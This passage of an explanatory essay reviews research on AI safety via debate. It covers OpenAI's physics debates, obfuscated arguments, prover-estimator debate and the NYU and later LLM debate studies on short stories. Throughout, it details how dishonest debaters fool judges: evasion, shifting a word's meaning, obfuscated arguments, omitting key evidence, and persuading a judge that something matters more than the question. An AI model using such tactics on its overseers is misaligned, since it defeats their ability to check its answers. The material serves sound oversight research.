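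That trick works because many judges reread the evidence before deciding. According to the guide, this review is sometimes the main basis for the decision. Other judges refuse to reread evidence because they think that would be doing the debaters' work, and at least one national tournament has banned the practice. Even a judge who rereads everything may be reading the team's own copy, and by then the debaters can no longer argue about what it means.

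Irving and colleagues require material shown to the judge to be genuine, in order to remove this uncertainty during the debate. Later experimenters met this requirement with software that certifies quotations as verbatim, so a judge can trust the words without anyone making an accusation. But the software would also certify the first sentence of the Lopez passage on its own, and the other debater would still have to point out the second.

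Tournaments can provide something similar. In CARD, an American college format, all evidence must come from a shared library, and both sides share outlines of their arguments before the round. *Adjudicating a CARD Debate*, a guide for judges, bars outside material and tells judges not to reward speed or technical tricks. The format is in regular use. Gonzaga University's *Gonzaga Debate Claims Third Consecutive CARD National Championship* reports on its national tournament in April 2026. A shared library makes misquotation much easier to catch, though an article in it can still be wrong. Policy debate's lack of such a guarantee is therefore a choice of format, one that lets students do their own research.

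### Questions without binding answers

A policy debate round includes plenty of quoted evidence and 12 minutes of cross-examination. British Parliamentary debate bans researching the motion and allows only brief, optional questions, so the claim that competitive debaters have no sources and never face cross-examination fits that format better.

Cross-examination lets policy debaters expose weak evidence. An opponent could ask the student with the Lopez card whether Lopez thinks national insurance would cut total spending. If she says yes, the opponent can read out the second sentence. If she says it depends on hospital prices, she has weakened her own tag. But she can also talk about administrative costs until the three minutes run out, and the judge may not notice that she never answered.

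An answer doesn't bind her either. Suppose she admits that the plan would need price caps, and her partner later argues that it would save money without them. The opponents can point out the contradiction, but doing so uses their own speaking time, and the judge has to have remembered the answer or written it down. The association's rules on evidence set no penalty for contradicting an earlier answer.

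Clipping is a partial exception. A student commits it only if she claims to have read all the highlighted text, so her answer to "Did you read all of the yellow highlighting?" can decide the round. The 3NR says that many disputes start with a misunderstanding over this kind of question, and advises students who aren't certain to say "I intended to do so, yes".

In the prime-counting debate, Alice could not change a count after giving it. If she could tell Bob that there are three primes from 11 to 15 and later say she had meant two, he would have no fixed claim to challenge. Debaters can change their claims this way much more easily in ordinary language, and OpenAI's researchers later tried to prevent it by letting debaters question an earlier copy of their opponent.

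## OpenAI's physics debates, where dishonest debaters could still escape

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI held debates between people on physics questions. The dishonest debaters often got away with defending wrong answers, even though the honest debaters knew the right ones. An argument for a wrong answer must go wrong somewhere, and an opponent who understands the physics should be able to point out where.

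### Questions, debaters and judges

Human debaters stood in for AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In each debate, two people who understood a problem argued about it in front of a judge who found it confusing. One defended the correct answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer.

The debaters were contractors and researchers on the project, and Barnes and colleagues don't describe any of them as competitive debaters. In August 2020, Barnes posted *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, an advertisement for more people to play the dishonest side. Applicants had to understand the physics and be "very good at argumentation and deception", but Barnes didn't ask for tournament experience.

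The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. (It stays the same.) The researchers wanted questions that debaters could reliably answer but attentive judges often couldn't.

The team had to work to find questions with one clear answer. They had trouble with a problem about slinkies, because videos show what a slinky does but none of the debaters could explain why. Other problems were vague enough that a reasonable person could defend a different answer. By December 2020, according to Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, the team had added a "question-definer", whom the debaters could ask what a question meant. This person knew no more physics than the judges and didn't see the debate.

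The team first planned to collect many verdicts from workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They would have compared these verdicts with the workers' answers before reading anything and after reading a single explanation, which might be right or wrong. They later chose a simpler and more demanding target, that judges be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. If honesty has the systematic advantage the theory predicts, judges should almost always pick the honest side.

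Barnes and colleagues describe how particular debates failed rather than how often the honest side won. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes called the work "fiddling around" and thought "experiments" was a slightly strong word for it. The results are therefore much better evidence that certain tricks exist than of how often they succeed.

### Evasion and control of the framing

In the early debates, the two debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. The honest debater was supposed to find the flaw in the other's argument and keep the discussion there, but the dishonest debater could usually think of a way to move on.

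In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater avoided answering by pretending not to understand what "varying" meant and asking a question of their own. The judge then had two open questions to keep track of. Many debates ended up with each side repeating the most convincing part of its case.

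The dishonest debater could also win by choosing how to break up the problem, because some breakdowns of a physics problem lead to the wrong answer even if every statement along the way is true. If the dishonest debater presented such a breakdown convincingly, the honest one had to spend the debate attacking it, which seemed to go worse than presenting a positive case. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, raised a related worry that attack and defence might be unequal, as they are known to be in policy debate.

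The team first suspected that the judges were the problem, because Mechanical Turk workers tend to rush. But the debates were still unreliable when the judges were very capable and motivated, could interact with the debaters, and spent about an hour on each case.

So even when a question has a right answer, which is rare in tournaments, a dishonest debater can escape if the judge can't recognise that answer. The judge hears two confident debaters accuse each other of a mistake and doesn't know which accusation to look into.

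### An iceberg with two displacements

Another trick was changing a word's meaning between two steps of an argument. In a debate about an iceberg floating in a tub of water, with an air bubble inside the ice, a debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

We can see what is wrong with this by using some invented numbers. Suppose the ice weighs 920 grams and has a volume of 1,000 cubic centimetres, and the bubble takes up another 200 cubic centimetres below the waterline. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the iceberg displaces 920 cubic centimetres, made up of 720 of ice and 200 of air. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the iceberg sinks until 920 cubic centimetres of ice are under water. More ice is now below the surface, but the water level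 hasn't changed.

| Meaning of "displacement" | Before | After | "It increases" | "If it increases, the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice below the waterline | 720 cm³ | 920 cm³ | True | False |
| Ice and trapped air below the waterline | 920 cm³ | 920 cm³ | False | True |

Neither meaning makes both steps true. But if Bob, the honest debater, disputes the first step, Alice can say she meant only the ice. If he disputes the second, she can say she meant the air as well. Bob can try to explain the switch to the judge, but he has little space, and the judge may have only just learned what displacement is. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations didn't work reliably.

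The researchers couldn't simply penalise ambiguous statements, because honest debaters make them too. Even in the prime-counting game, Alice could exploit the ambiguity of "between 5 and 10", which may or may not include 5.

### Narrowing the debate to one claim

Barnes told Filan that the poor quality of political debate had once made AI debate seem unpromising. Barnes came to think this was weak evidence, because people have made little effort to design debates that find the truth. The OpenAI team spent much of its time on designing such debates.

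Its first remedy was to make the debaters narrow their disagreement. Under the 2019 rules, each debater supports a position with two to four claims, then raises objections to the other's argument. The side receiving an objection can accept it, which makes it part of that side's argument, or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. This continues until the debaters reach the round limit or have no challenged objections left. The judge then decides the last round, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

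A dishonest debater can no longer ignore a question and talk about something else, as long as the debate focuses on the part of the argument that contains the mistake. The judge can't choose that part without knowing where the mistake is. The debaters do know, but the dishonest one will try to steer the debate away from it. In 2019, OpenAI's team let the dishonest debater choose the focus, to make the test harder for the honest one.

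Barnes and Christiano later let a debater give up some reward to add a round and choose its subject. This is worthwhile for Bob if he knows where Alice's mistake is. If Alice keeps giving up reward to examine Bob's sound argument, she never finds a mistake that would make up for the loss. Losing reward also stops her from repeating the same question to keep the debate from ending.

Narrowing is a problem when every claim is true but the argument as a whole is misleading, because Bob has no false claim to pursue. Barnes and Christiano therefore also let debaters argue about which answer the claims support.

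The 2019 rules also made the turns symmetrical by having both debaters write at the same time, make their own case and attack the other's. This prevents either side from presenting the only positive case or, like the affirmative team in policy debate, having the last word.

Finally, the team told the judge to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. Under that assumption, anything both debaters accept is true, and a debater caught misleading the judge should lose. Looking for one lie is easier than weighing two long arguments. A tournament judge has no reason to assume that either team is perfectly honest, because the draw assigns the sides and both teams may exaggerate. The assumption can also be false in AI training, where both debaters may lie. Barnes and colleagues worried that a judge who rewards only complete honesty would give a model no credit for becoming slightly more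 honest.

Judges may not follow their instructions, either. Barnes recalled an example from policy debate in which a team argued that its answer should win because this would make debate more engaging and so benefit students. An AI debater might similarly persuade a judge that something matters more than the question. The OpenAI team had assumed that judges would follow instructions.

Narrowing the debate made the problem of shifting meanings worse. Each argument could be at most 250 characters long, and a claim is easier to reinterpret when separated from the rest of the debate. By the last round, the judge might be looking at only one half of the iceberg argument, and Alice could defend that half with whichever meaning suited it.

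### Questioning a copy of the debater

Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but there would be far too many. Chelsea Voss, a colleague who had worked on a similar problem in complexity theory, suggested asking a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later.

With AI systems, the software can easily save a copy of Alice when she makes her statement about displacement. Bob can later ask the copy whether she meant the ice alone or the ice and the air. The copy doesn't know which step Bob will challenge, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning.

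Bob challenges the second step if the copy says that Alice meant only the ice, and the first step if it says that she meant the air too. Under the 2019 rules, he can ask about ten fresh copies the same question, and none of them knows what the others answered. If they contradict each other or refuse to answer, he can show this to the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge has to read only the answers that a debater quotes.

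As a copy of the same model, Bob can also often predict what Alice's copies will say and plan his challenge accordingly.

Tournaments can't reproduce this, because a student under cross-examination has heard the whole round and can guess what the questioner wants to prove. Nobody can return her to the state she was in an hour earlier or question ten copies of her.

Barnes and colleagues devised two substitutes for their human debaters. One lets a debater who gets an unexpected answer go back to the disputed statement and replay the debate from there. It works only if both sides act in good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back forever.

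The other substitute uses teams of two. Alice's partner waits outside the room and later answers the same question after reading only the debate and Alice's notes up to the disputed statement. Bob's partner then tries to tell which answer came from Alice's partner, and Bob's team wins if he guesses correctly. OpenAI hadn't tested this version, and a reader quickly pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so a team whose chance of winning has fallen below 50% should demand the test whether or not anyone has cheated.

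In theory, questioning copies makes debate much more powerful. The original game can't solve problems beyond PSPACE, because everything it depends on has to fit into a transcript the judge can read. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a computation that takes exponentially many steps and uses more memory than the judge could read. Bob wants to know what was in the memory halfway through, but Alice can only summarise it. Some memory states that fit her summary agree with the first half of the computation and others with the second, so Bob can't tell which half to challenge.

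With copies, Bob can ask about any single bit of the memory, so Alice must settle on all the bits beforehand or risk contradicting herself. Barnes and colleagues prove that this takes debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Theorists believe NEXP is much larger than PSPACE.

The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the new game has no equilibrium. A dishonest Alice wants her copies to agree with each other but be unpredictable to Bob, who is also a copy of her. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players. Teammates lose unless they make the same move, but they can't agree on it secretly. If there is no equilibrium, training may never settle on any strategy, including honesty.

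### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The copies seemed to help in practice, but Barnes and Christiano then found a kind of cheating that none of these rules prevents, called an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

The simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test proves it has prime factors, but finding them is far harder. Suppose Alice says it has none. One of the factors must be smaller than the number's square root, so she divides the numbers up to that square root into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob knows one claim is false, but he can only guess which. If she divides the range he picks in the same way, he has to guess again. After 20 guesses, the chance that he is still looking at the range with the factor is about one in a million.

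The judge can't simply believe Bob when he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a long, sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate. An honest debater could explain that a mistake in the short proof behind the quick test would be easy to find, while a factor is hard to find. They were more worried that Alice could do something similar with ordinary-looking claims.

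Formal logic gives Alice a general way to defend a false statement *F*. She picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, then claims both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". The first claim is wrong if *A* is false, and the second is wrong if *A* is true, so exactly one of them is false. Bob can't tell which unless he knows whether *A* is true. Alice can defend each claim in the same way with a new statement. After ten levels, her argument has 1,024 steps, only one of which is false.

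A longer speech would help a policy debater who drops arguments for lack of time, but it would help Bob only if he could check a large part of Alice's argument.

Barnes came across a natural example while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. The honest side had a good argument that the distances were equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that they differed. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

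As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could make such an argument for every physics question they had studied. Honest arguments didn't look clearly different, because they were long too. In one pair of honest arguments, less than half of the tree contained about 30 questions. By the end of a branch, the honest debater might be almost certain of a step that the dishonest one gave a 96% chance. To favour the honest side, the judge would often need to be at least 99% sure, which is a lot to expect from someone who has just learned the concepts.

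A debater can't always write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's reasoning can be short while the version a person could check is too long for the system to produce. An expert may also know something from experience rather than an argument. A physicist, for example, may have learned that reasoning about energy usually works better than reasoning about forces. To defend that in a debate, she would have to go back over all the problems she learned it from.

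Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with realistic computing power might be reliable only on problems in MA, where one side can write out an argument short enough to check in full. But they had less evidence for this than for the earlier failures. Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that the dishonest debater's strategy works. They had written some of these arguments and judged from looking at them that someone could become good at this with practice.

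### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, no longer requires Bob to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They break up that claim in the same way, and a human judge checks the last one.

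Suppose Alice's argument needs ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice earns a reward proportional to his error, but only if she correctly says whether his probability is too high or too low. Whichever claim she picks is probably true, in which case his 90% is only ten points too low. If she divides that claim into ten more in the same way, his error falls to about one point. So she can't earn much from an argument whose mistake neither of them can find.

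The rules also have to stop Bob from rejecting everything. If he gives a low probability to a true claim, he must either keep giving wrong estimates for its parts or contradict his earlier estimate. Alice can point out the contradiction or wait for the human judge to show that he was wrong. The rewards grow each round so that this correction outweighs anything she lost earlier.

Whether it outweighs her losses depends on how sensitive the argument is to small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number, ρ. If each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. An argument that fails if any one of its ten steps fails has a ρ of 10. If two thirds of the studies of a drug report that it works, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are.

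For an argument with *d* levels, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least

1/ρ^(*d*+1)

against any estimator, however powerful. A prover who gives the right answer with probability *p* can't expect more than about

*p*/ρ^(*d*+1)

against a good estimator. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, an honest prover gets at least 1/256, while one who is right half the time gets at most about 1/512. Honesty pays better, though the difference is so small that training may need many debates to detect it.

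The guarantee for honest provers depends mainly on the argument being stable, meaning that ρ is small, and on Alice being able to answer every smaller claim that comes up. Bob can defeat a dishonest Alice without either condition, so the protocol fails by rejecting true arguments rather than by accepting false ones. Long mathematical proofs are an obvious example, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving those to a computer proof checker. The physicist who trusts energy arguments from experience might also lose, because she can't break her reason into claims she knows how to answer.

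Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but not unlimited power. The proven limit on how much he needs grows about eightfold with each additional claim per round, so it is realistic only if Alice divides her argument into a few claims at a time.

The main theorem in the first version of the proof contained an error in the definition of stability, which three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed. The corrected version, from July 2026, shows that a good enough Bob exists. But the method it uses to construct him requires the correct answers, which nobody would have in practice, so developers would have to hope that training produces him.

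Guan and Hou tried this with small language models, with one to eight billion parameters, on questions about long passages of text. Larger models judged the final claims, and Guan and Hou trained the estimator directly on those judgments. This should have made the estimator's task easier than in the theory, but its accuracy stayed at around 60%. In a sample debate, it gave every claim a probability near 50%, even though it was given the passage. The prover barely changed during training and often produced smaller claims that had little to do with the original one.

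Guan and Hou don't regard this as a refutation of the theory. Their models were weak, their debates were short, and the judgments used for training were unreliable. They attribute the failure mainly to a gap between what the rules reward and what this kind of training can teach, though this is hard to separate from the effect of the models' size. They didn't get as far as testing obfuscated arguments. They recommend first training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and introducing arguments with hidden flaws only once both models can handle ordinary ones.

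## Debates over short stories, with experienced debaters and checkable quotations

The judges of the physics debates had no document to check the debaters' claims against. Researchers at New York University ran debates about short stories instead, where the answer depends on a text that the debaters can quote. In their first two studies, both from 2022, the arguments didn't help the judges. In a third, from 2023, most of the debaters came from the university's debate team, and the judges were right 84% of the time.

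All three studies used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, the researchers kept the right answer and one tempting wrong answer, and had somebody argue for each.

### Arguments by freelance writers

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers through the freelancing website Upwork, choosing them by the quality of their sample arguments. Each writer read a story and argued for one answer in at most 500 characters, supported by up to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus of 10 cents for each judge they persuaded to choose a right answer and 50 cents for each they persuaded to choose a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

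The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, who had 90 seconds with the full story, enough to search it but not to read it. They saw the story alone, the story with the writers' quotations, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer was one that hurried readers had fallen for and careful readers had considered the best decoy. On these, the workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations and 71.7% with the quotations and arguments. The quotations helped, but the arguments added no clear benefit. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, in some cases after finding them misleading.

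The writers had worked independently, so neither side could point out the other's mistakes. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues therefore paid about a dozen freelancers to write replies to the original arguments. Most had writing experience, and many had degrees in subjects such as English. The researchers also chose judges more carefully, keeping the best 16 of 32 from a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment.

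The replies didn't help either. Judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after reading the first arguments and 72.2% after reading the replies. These differences were not statistically significant. The researchers then changed the payments so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. The judges abstained more often, but the arguments still had no significant effect on their accuracy.

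The arguments may have failed to help because the judges could already get about three-quarters of the questions right by searching the story themselves, which left the writers little to add. Poor writing probably wasn't the reason. When the researchers graded a sample, the average argument scored above 7 out of 10, and at least 85% of the replies clearly answered the argument they were meant to.

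The researchers also noticed that some questions were more debatable than others. If a question was about an event in the story, the writer defending the wrong answer had to lie or take facts out of context. If it was about the story's mood, both answers could be reasonable, as both sides of a tournament motion can be.

### A hidden story and certified quotations

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) made the judge depend on the debaters by hiding the story. The judge saw only the question, the two answers and whatever the debaters chose to write or quote.

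Nineteen people served as debaters in some debates and judges in others. Twelve were undergraduates on the debate team, all with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were members of the research team, three of whom had also competed for at least a year. The last was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument.

The judge began each debate by estimating how likely each answer was to be right. The two debaters, randomly assigned their answers, wrote opening speeches without seeing each other's, then took turns. Each speech could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted certified quotations in yellow, so the judge knew that they matched the story word for word. A debater could still paraphrase or misdescribe the story in the rest of the speech.

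After each round, the judge could ask questions, demand particular evidence and update the probabilities. The judge then either ended the debate or asked for another round. The software withheld each pair of speeches until both were finished, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write theirs and the delay could have revealed who they were.

The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questioned a single expert who had to defend an assigned answer. The judge knew that this answer was wrong half the time. The consultant could write and quote twice as much as a debater, so that both formats allowed the same amount of text per round. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent the worst case of training an AI system on human ratings, in which the system learns to sound right to people who can't check its answers.

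### Scoring the judge

The judge's score for a debate was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is 0, for a judge who is certain of the right answer after one round.

Like the cash prizes in the tournament experiment, this rule rewards people for reporting what they believe. The penalty for an extra round is small. Michael and colleagues calculated that a judge who is 90% sure should continue even if she expects the next round to raise her confidence by only two percentage points.

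Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to that debater's answer, with no penalty for length. A losing debater could therefore gain a lot by creating a little doubt. If the judge's confidence in a wrong answer rose from 1% to 10%, the dishonest debater gained 3.3 points and the honest one lost only about 0.14. Participants earned an hourly wage whatever their scores, but leaderboards ranked them separately as judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters.

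One published example is about "The Cool War", a story in which a Russian spy called Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cuban agents. The question is why he does it. The right answer is that he wants to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans.

The debater for the wrong answer had a good quotation, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The other debater quoted later scenes in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car and the police arrest them. The judge's confidence in the right answer went from 50% to 30%, then 60%, then 99%. The score was log₂(0.99) − 0.1, or about −0.11, with the 0.1 deducted for the two extra rounds the judge had requested.

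The researchers also ran this question as a consultancy and with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, in place of the human experts.

| "The Cool War" | Rounds | Final probability of the right answer | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 3 | 99% | −0.11 |
| Human consultancy, wrong answer assigned | 11 | 40% | −1.82 |
| GPT-4 debate | 7 | 65% | −0.92 |
| GPT-4 consultancy, right answer assigned | 3 | 99% | −0.11 |

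The human consultant repeated the line about the United States in speech after speech. When the judge asked what evidence an opposing debater would use, the consultant admitted that the Cubans were arrested but left out the invoice in the stolen car. The judge asked for the story's opening and closing lines, a plot summary and proof that this was the real Pashkov, but didn't know to ask about a car. The two copies of GPT-4 kept returning to the same two quotations until the judge gave up, calling the debate "circular at this point".

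Michael and colleagues picked this example because it shows the differences so clearly. Across all the questions, the differences were smaller.

### Accuracy and mistakes

| Condition | Number | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
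| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

When the experts were human, judges were right more often in debates than in consultancies (p = 0.04) and took fewer rounds to decide. The debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Human debate was the only condition in which the average score was better than −1, the score a judge would get by answering 50% at the start and stopping there.

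The evidence for the ten-point difference is not very strong. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates had begun. By then the mix of judges and debaters had changed, and everyone had more practice at debate. When the researchers allowed for differences between judges, the p-value was 0.0487, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Human consultants who had to defend a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of all consultancies where the judge got the answer wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Certified quotations don't prevent this, because a consultant can quote accurately and still skip the passage that matters, just as a policy debater can skip the second sentence on a card.

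A patient judge could sometimes find a passage the consultant had left out. In a consultancy about a story called "Muck Man", the consultant argued that people had their bodies altered for life on other planets mainly to gain superhuman powers. Each quotation carried numbers showing where it came from in the story, so the judge could ask for the words between quotations. Those words described a law that let convicts earn their freedom sooner by working in an altered body, which supported the other answer. The judge took many rounds to find this passage, and the researchers say such successes were unusual.

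In debates, the opponent could supply what the dishonest side left out, but only if the opponent noticed the omission and the judge let the debate continue. Of the debates that judges got wrong, 46% had an honest debater who failed to use important evidence, 38% had a judge who overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and 33% had a judge who stopped too soon, either after one round or immediately after changing sides. A debate could have several of these faults. Judges got only about 25 debates wrong, so other, less common faults occurred just two or three times.

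In a debate about a story called "The Avenger", for example, the judge read one speech from each side, expected no useful follow-up, and ended the debate with 70% confidence in the wrong answer. That mistake took 1.74 points off the judge's score, whereas another round would have taken off only 0.05. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges stopped early because another round took time and effort, which the scoring rule didn't count. They recommend making judges wait at least one more round after the opening speeches or a change of mind.

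Some of the answers marked correct were wrong. One question asked for the specialties of the Red and Green Doctors in a story called "Rx" and offered "Blood, Brain" or "Unknown". The debater for "Blood, Brain" told the judge at once that neither answer was correct, and quoted a line showing that the specialties were medicine and surgery. The judge chose "Unknown" because nobody had shown that the Green Doctor treated brains. The verdict is recorded as correct, although the losing debater had told the truth about the story. Michael and colleagues estimated from the debaters' ratings of the questions that even an expert would agree with the answer key only about 92.5% of the time.

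### What the debate team's experience shows

The study can't show whether training in debate explains the 84%. Fifteen of the 19 participants had competed in debating, but no group of people without such training argued under the same rules. The only less skilled debater was GPT-4.

GPT-4 is a poor substitute for an untrained human debater. Although it could read the story instantly, it quoted less than half as much as the human experts in each round, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition, compared with 3% for people. It was also bad at lying, probably because OpenAI had trained it to be helpful and honest. When GPT-4 was a consultant, judges chose the right answer 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time if it defended the right one.

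Michael and colleagues nevertheless see a trend in the results. When the experts are people rather than GPT-4, judges' accuracy is higher in debates (84% versus 78%) and lower in consultancies (74% versus 80%). They would expect this pattern if experts' skill helps judges when two experts oppose each other and hurts them when only one expert argues. But neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from either human result, and GPT-4 differs from student debaters in many ways besides skill.

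To isolate the effect of tournament experience, researchers would need to recruit people with similar reading ability but no debating background. They would also need to vary the judges and debaters separately. The New York judges came from the same group as the debaters, so experience could have helped people argue or helped them judge.

The judges brought some tournament habits with them. In the human debate about "The Cool War", the judge ruled against the losing side partly because it had not contested its opponent's evidence, which is how tournament judges treat a dropped argument. But the losing debater had spent that last speech typing out a long quotation that the judge had twice asked for. The verdict was right, but the debater's silence was weaker evidence than the judge thought.

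Judges also usually turned against a debater they caught in an obvious lie, even though they weren't told to. The 2018 proposal had a rule against exposed lies, but Michael and colleagues dropped it because an honest debater might misread the story. They asked judges only to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. In at least one debate, the honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

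The debates between experienced debaters are mainly useful as evidence against the pessimistic argument from tournaments. Both debaters knew how to argue and were randomly assigned the right or wrong answer, yet the one defending the right answer won about five times out of six. If technique alone had decided these debates, that side would have won about half of them.

There are two reasons not to rely heavily on this result. The dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that would have won. Michael and colleagues say this is hard to tell from the transcripts, because someone would have to invent a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it. The judges also had no stake in the answer, and before 91% of the debates they gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Many people would come to a debate about immigration with an opinion already formed, which is unlikely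 for a question like why Pashkov sold ammunition to the Cubans.

### Which changes mattered

The New York debates differed from the earlier studies in several ways at once.

| | One-turn study | Two-turn study | New York debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People arguing | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive debaters |
| Length | One argument a side | One argument and one reply a side | As long as the judge wanted |
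| Judge's questions | None | None | After every round |
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to five minutes a judgment | Only what the debaters quoted |
| Comparison | No arguments | No arguments | Consultancy |

Michael and colleagues suggest that the open-ended length made debaters more careful. A debater who knows there will be only one reply can risk a lie that would take two replies to expose. They also think the judge's questions helped, and that judges with access to the story may have paid little attention to the arguments.

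The two studies also made different comparisons, as the last row of the table shows. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments were better than no arguments, while Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposed experts were better than one who might be lying. Debate could be better than a single expert who might be lying and still be no better than no arguments.

The New York debates also lacked several features of tournaments. The question had a recorded answer, and the judge's ranking depended on finding it. Debaters could take their time over a speech, so talking fast gained them nothing, and they all drew their evidence from the same story. The judge could question them and ask for another round if an argument needed an answer, whereas a policy debate judge has to sit silently. The main tournament features that remained were assigned sides and rankings. Because the researchers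 changed so many features at once, their results can't show which change mattered most.

Later experiments with AI debaters help narrow it down. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the stories and certified the quotations, but their debates always lasted three rounds. Human judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters after each round or only read the finished transcript. This surprised the researchers, since questions should let a judge steer a debate towards whatever is still unclear.

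So neither the judge's questions nor the power to end the debate seems necessary for a good result. The most likely reason Parrish and colleagues found no benefit is that the studies differed in whether the judge could read the story, though the later study also had different debaters. Elasky and colleagues similarly conclude from this research that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that debaters help partly by finding the relevant lines.

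### AI debaters and the same kind of stories

Khan and colleagues produced much better debates with language models than Michael and colleagues had a year earlier. With GPT-4 Turbo as the debater, human judges were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. When GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, it was right 76% of the time in debates and 54% in consultancies. Without help from experts, human judges were right 60% of the time and the AI judge 48%.

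The researchers also tested what happens as debaters become more persuasive. A model wrote up to 16 versions of each speech, and a second model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. This made judges less accurate in consultancies but more accurate in debates, where it helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one.

This partly answers the worry that dishonest debaters in New York had missed their best strategies, since these debaters had at least searched for more convincing lies. But picking the best of 16 drafts applies only mild pressure compared with training. Khan and colleagues also note that their models had been trained in ways that tend to make them honest, so the results may not hold for a model that is inclined to deceive.

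The researchers say their results depend on certified quotations. Without them, a debater for the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer is right, and a judge who has never seen the real one couldn't tell. They expect practical uses of debate to need an equivalent, such as trusted sources or experimental data. A policy debate judge is closer to having no such protection, because the judge must rely on the opposing team to catch a doctored card.

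*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* went further and trained a model to win. The researchers first trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on existing debates, including the ones from New York, so the model learned from the debate team's arguments. The model then practised against copies of itself. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts.

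The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points as the debaters improved, although nobody had told them which answers were right. Training a consultant the same way made it more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

The team also tried to find out why two experts are better than one, by comparing debate with three kinds of consultancy:

- Single consultancy: the judge reads one expert, who defends the wrong answer half the time. The judge was right 68% of the time.
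- Ensembled consultancy: the judge reads an expert for each answer separately, and the researchers average the two verdicts. Accuracy was 72%.
- Double consultancy: the judge reads both experts together, but neither expert has seen the other's argument. Accuracy was 75%.

In full debates, where each side could reply to the other, accuracy was 77%. Most of the nine-point gain over a single consultant therefore came from seeing the case for both answers, and at most two points came from the replies. One-round debates, which had no replies, were as accurate as two-round debates.

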